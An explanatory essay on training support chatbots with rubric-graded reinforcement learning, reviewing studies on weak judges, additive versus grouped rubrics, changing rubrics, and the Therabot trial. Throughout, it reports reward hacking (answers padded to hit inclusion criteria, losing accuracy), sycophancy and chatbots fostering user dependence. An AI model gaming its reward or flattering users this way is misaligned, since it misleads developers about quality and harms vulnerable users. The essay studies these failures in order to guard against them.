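| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
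| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the new credits. That rate leaves out credits the model already had, so it isn't the false share of the final score. The weak judge's score kept rising long after real improvement had stopped. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Models two and four times as large showed the same rise in false credits under the weak judge.

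Some of the strong judge's remaining errors (the 15–21%) may be the panel's mistakes, because the strong judge matched medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel members did.

The team sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement, and in 35% it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Fidelity codes contain many multi-part requirements, including the CTRS item on agenda setting, so a judge could give a chatbot full credit for doing only the easiest part.

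Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the judge's own scores showed no problem. A developer without access to clinicians could use this measure to decide when to stop training. But it only shows whether the model is still learning the rubric, so it would not flag the promise to Dana.

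### Full marks for a worse answer

The panel of three models compared final answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the answers had changed.

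| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length.

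The evidence for this cause is correlational, because the team didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. As answers to the same question began to meet more inclusion criteria, they also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. The model seems to have produced more claims rather than become less accurate about medicine. The team also trained each configuration only once.

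The judges without the rubric also had some criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. The trained model's main weakness was writing long answers with mistakes, so these instructions may have inflated the preference for the original.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a similar reversal with other models. Two judges, not shown a rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Both preferred the trained model in general dialogue and creative writing, but they disagreed on science. Neither study tested counselling, but emotional support is probably closer to dialogue than to medical questions, so the medical results may exaggerate the danger for a support chatbot.

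### Counselling codes as lists

Codes for motivational interviewing are less lopsided than the medical rubrics, because raters also count utterances that a counsellor should avoid, such as confrontation. But the summary formulas set only a minimum for recommended techniques, with no maximum. For example, any share of complex reflections above 50% counts as good, including 100%.

A system called DIIR shows what a very high share can look like. It uses a language model to derive rules from good human counselling sessions, then picks the best-fitting rule to guide each reply. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) compared DIIR with a plain counselling prompt and with the paper's own system, also called CAMI, which infers how ready the client is to change and searches for a topic that matters to them. All three used GPT-4o and talked to the same simulated clients.

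| | Complex share of reflections | Clients motivated to change by the end | Rating for cultivating change talk (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.6% | 31.5% | 2.33 |
| DIIR | 82.4% | 34.7% | 2.21 |
| CAMI | 57.3% | 53.1% | 2.62 |

In high-quality human sessions, the share was 51.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that DIIR may overuse complex reflections, and the table's other columns are consistent with this. DIIR had more than twice the plain prompt's share, but it motivated only about six more clients in 190 sessions, and its rating for drawing out reasons to change was slightly lower. Still, DIIR and CAMI differ in many ways, so the table doesn't show that the reflections did harm.

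Nobody trained DIIR on the code, so this isn't reward hacking, but a reward for the share of complex reflections would favour DIIR. Training on that reward would push a chatbot past DIIR's 82%, because each additional complex reflection would raise the reward. A developer could fix this particular flaw by giving no credit above 50%, much as *EIBench* gives none for calming a user beyond the target.

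A cap wouldn't improve the content of the reflections. The experts who reviewed CAMI's sessions complained that it kept reflecting the positive side of the client's problem behaviour. If the chatbot told Dana, "A drink is the one comfort you can count on," a rater could count it as a complex reflection, even though it is an argument for drinking. A judge using the MITI's rating for softening sustain talk might notice the problem, if the developer included that rating in the reward.

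Fidelity codes also rely on sessions ending. Raters using the MITI or the CTRS score one session at a time, and neither code has an item for how often a client comes, at what hour, or whether they have stopped turning to anyone else. With a human supporter, scheduled appointments mostly settle these things, and a supervisor can raise them. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, lists constant availability and memory of earlier conversations among the attractions of AI therapists. Dana could have a session at 2 a.m. every night, each scoring highly for empathy and collaboration, and end up unable to face a night without one. The CTRS item on homework does direct clients towards life outside the session, but a chatbot could also assign homework in every one of these nightly sessions.

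A developer could add criteria for this, such as ending a conversation once it has served its purpose, or asking who else Dana could talk to. The judge would need to see the history of her visits, because it can't tell from one good reply that it is the thirtieth in thirty nights. The judge can read a month of conversations and still score only the latest reply, without seeing how Dana responds to it, so this doesn't require a long credit horizon.

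### Better judges and lists of prohibitions

A better judge reduces the damage. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without the rubric, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Developers keep using weak judges partly because GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. But even a perfect judge would give full marks to the reply with the promise.

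Adding criteria for what to avoid reduces the faults on the list. In TherapyGym, the chatbot trained with penalties for four safety violations missed far fewer crises than the one trained without them. Similar penalties could cover making promises, diagnosing people who aren't present, and taking sides in a family quarrel. But someone has to think of each fault first, and training may well produce one that nobody listed.

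### Scoring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes the problem mostly to how rubrics add up points, and much less to what they omit. When a judge scores each criterion separately and the reward is the sum, an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points by meeting several easy ones. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn as many points as a reminder to drink water.

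The study tested this before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting key advice was no larger than the effect of rewording. Developers of support chatbots could easily run the same test by deleting the question about Dana's drinking from a good reply to her and checking whether the score falls.

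The proposed remedy is a *protocol-level rubric*. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains.

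For Dana, one group of criteria might require the chatbot to ask about the drinking, explain why it is asking, and make it easy for her not to answer. Another might require it to reflect her hurt about her sister, ask what happened, and ask what she wants to do. If each criterion is worth one point and the points are added, a reply that meets two criteria in each group scores 4/6 (0.67), while a reply that meets all three drinking criteria and leaves her sister for later scores 3/6 (0.50). If a group earns points only when all its criteria are met, the first reply scores 0 and the second still scores 0.50, so the second now ranks higher.

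If the chances of meeting different criteria are independent, the gain in expected reward from learning to meet one criterion every time, having never met it before, is

group's share of the total weight × probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group

In Dana's example, each group has half the weight. If the chatbot meets each of the other two criteria in a group 30% of the time, learning the third adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 to the reward. If it meets them 90% of the time, learning the third adds 0.405. Under simple addition, it would add 1/6, or about 0.17, in both cases. Grouping therefore rewards the chatbot much more for completing a stage than for meeting one criterion alone.

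The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical prompts with several versions of the reward. In the table, "coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly and prominently.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
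|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum of separate points wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote about half as much and met both. Shorter answers alone didn't help, but combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. This is good evidence that adding up separate points causes some of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to missing criteria.

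This is weaker evidence that missing criteria don't matter. Even with protocol-level rubrics, the trained model still scored 17 points below the original, and its answers were about three times as long. Points still add up across groups, so extra material raises the score. The failure clauses also add new prohibitions, though removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

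For counselling, the most useful result may be that one score for the whole list did about as well as the specially designed groups. Supervisors already score counsellors this way when they give an overall rating for empathy instead of counting reflections. The study also suggests that imitation could be an even simpler option. When the team trained the model to imitate ready-made answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage to about 35. Imitation lowered its scores more on some tests outside medicine, and in TherapyGym, copying human therapists made the chatbot's score worse, so the result seems to depend a great deal on what the model copies.

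All of these tests used single answers. In a conversation, a supporter may have good reason to meet one criterion now and leave the others until Dana has replied. With all-or-nothing groups, the supporter would get no credit for that unless the designers limited each group to criteria meant for the same turn.

### Rubrics that change with the conversation or the chatbot

A fixed list can also become unsuitable partway through a conversation. Huang and colleagues, whose system writes a new rubric for every turn, argue that fixed rubrics don't account for changes in a user's needs. On a benchmark of simulated users, their chatbot scored 91.4 out of 100 with the full changing rubric. It scored 64.2 when the criteria still changed but understanding, validation and encouragement had equal weight throughout, and 41.6 when the weights still changed but the same six criteria applied at every turn.

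These differences are large, but the benchmark measures how simulated users feel, so a higher score could partly mean that the chatbot has become better at pleasing them. In a blind comparison, fifteen human judges with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred the new chatbot, choosing its reply 51.5% of the time and those of the two rival chatbots about 24% each.

The rubrics themselves are less impressive. Huang and colleagues tested their rubric writer on 166 pairs of replies that people had already ranked. A judge using the generated rubrics scored the better reply higher in 59% of pairs and lower in 29%, with ties in the rest. A clinician also can't check a new rubric for each turn of thousands of conversations, whereas a fixed list of six criteria needs checking only once. And because the rubric writer was trained partly on people's preferences between replies, its rubrics can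 reproduce a preference for agreeable ones. Huang and colleagues warn that such a reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

Their rubric writer also stopped learning before the chatbot's training began, so its criteria adapt to the user's state but not to new tricks the chatbot learns. Other researchers therefore revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe methods that compare the model's current answers with one another and write new criteria from the differences, so that the rubric covers faults nobody had seen when training started. They list this as a next step for their own work and didn't test it.

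Revising the rubric during training should work best on faults that are obvious once they appear, such as a chatbot praising its own empathy. It will work less well on faults that the reviser also rates highly. If a language model compares two replies to Dana and rates the one with the promise higher because it sounds warmer, it may add warmth to the rubric, and the next round of training would make promises more common. A clinician who reads a sample of conversations every few hundred training steps would be slower but might notice the problem.

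### Criteria written by someone who knows what happened

Rubrics usually omit things because their writers can't foresee what will matter. Someone who knows how a case turned out can more easily tell what mattered. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *CLR-voyance* to train a model for decisions in hospital wards.

They took records of real admissions and cut each one at a random point. The model in training saw only what came before the cut. A second model saw the whole record and used it to write a question about the next decision, a reference answer, and a rubric with weights from −10 to +10. The question had to be answerable from the earlier part alone, and at least one later event had to support the answer. A judge then scored the first model's answer against the rubric, which that model never saw.

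This is an unusually safe way to use outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored a step by having another model finish the task, hacking returned because the trained model could influence how the task ended. A hospital record already contains what happened to the patient, so the model can't earn reward by influencing the outcome. The simulated outcomes in *RLHS* lack this protection when they depend on what the chatbot said.

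The finished model scored 84.9% on the team's own test, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's score from about 75% to 78%, and the rest of the gain came from merging the trained model's weights with the original's. Doctors from two specialties judged 89% of a sample of the criteria relevant. The rubrics still rewarded completeness, even though they were written with knowledge of the outcome, and the model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. In blind comparisons, orthopaedic surgeons preferred the new model to GPT-5 86% of the time, but family doctors did so only 48% of the time. The surgeons welcomed exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the main point first and fewer tests.

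The team excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later record would show care that had gone well. The rubrics therefore contain little about how care goes wrong. They also rely on the doctors' next steps as evidence of the right care, although some patients recover despite a poor decision.

Something similar might work for counselling, using transcripts from clients whose later progress is on record. If a client like Dana had revealed in the fifth session that she was drinking every night, a rubric for the first session could give credit for a gentle question about sleep and alcohol. The rubric's writer would have to check that the first session contained a hint of the drinking. Otherwise, the chatbot would learn to treat every client as a possible problem drinker. The transcripts would also cover only human counsellors, so they couldn't show how having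 a counsellor available at two in the morning affects someone.

### Revising the process after a trial

People can also learn from outcomes without putting them into the reward. They can train a chatbot on its conduct, measure how its users do, and use the results to decide what to change in the training. The randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, is an example of such measurement.

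Therabot's makers revised it twice before the trial, after reading its replies and seeing problems that were clear without outcome data. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), they first trained it on conversations from peer-support websites. When a researcher said he was depressed, it answered that it didn't want to get out of bed either. They then trained it on transcripts of training videos for psychotherapists, and it said things like "Mm hmm, go on." For the version in the trial, they used dialogues the team had written to follow good practice in cognitive behavioural therapy.

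Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group after both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions among users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for worries about weight and body image, including any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

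The trial is much better evidence of benefit than a simulated user's mood, because it followed real people for two months using standard clinical questionnaires. But it doesn't show which part of the process helped. People on a waiting list get no attention, so the benefit could have come from the therapy techniques, from having something to talk to, or from expecting to improve. A comparison with another chatbot would help to separate these. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used that design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. With about 60 people in each group, a pilot like this can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and most rubric changes are likely to have smaller effects.

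The researchers' observations during the trial may be more useful for revising a rubric than the averages. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Each of those replies could suggest a new criterion. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average, often started conversations themselves, and used it more at times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, hadn't expected people to treat it almost like a friend. That might reflect a good working relationship or the start of dependence, and a rubric written for weekly sessions has no criterion for either. By July 2026 Therabot was in beta testing, with several more trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

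In training on outcomes, an algorithm chooses what to change, whether or not anyone understands why a reply worked. When people revise a process after a trial, they can read the conversations, form a view about why users improved, and refuse a change that raised scores for a bad reason. They have far fewer comparisons to learn from, because a trial like Therabot's takes months and gives one, while a training run can compare thousands of conversations. But trials can measure things that no reward during training could include, such as how people are doing long after they stop using the chatbot.

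But repeated revision is a slow form of selection on outcomes. Imagine ten versions of a chatbot that differ in how much lasting good they do and in how much they flatter. Suppose the two traits are unrelated and affect users' questionnaire answers equally. If the developer keeps the version with the best answers, it will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the typical version in both lasting good and flattery, even though no algorithm was trained on users' moods. OpenAI partly made this kind of choice when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o because users had liked it.

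Developers can limit this by adopting a change only if clinicians would support it without seeing the scores. They can also keep one measure, such as wellbeing six months after people stop using the chatbot, out of all decisions about revisions and use it only as a final check. If they use that measure to choose between versions, it is no longer an independent check.
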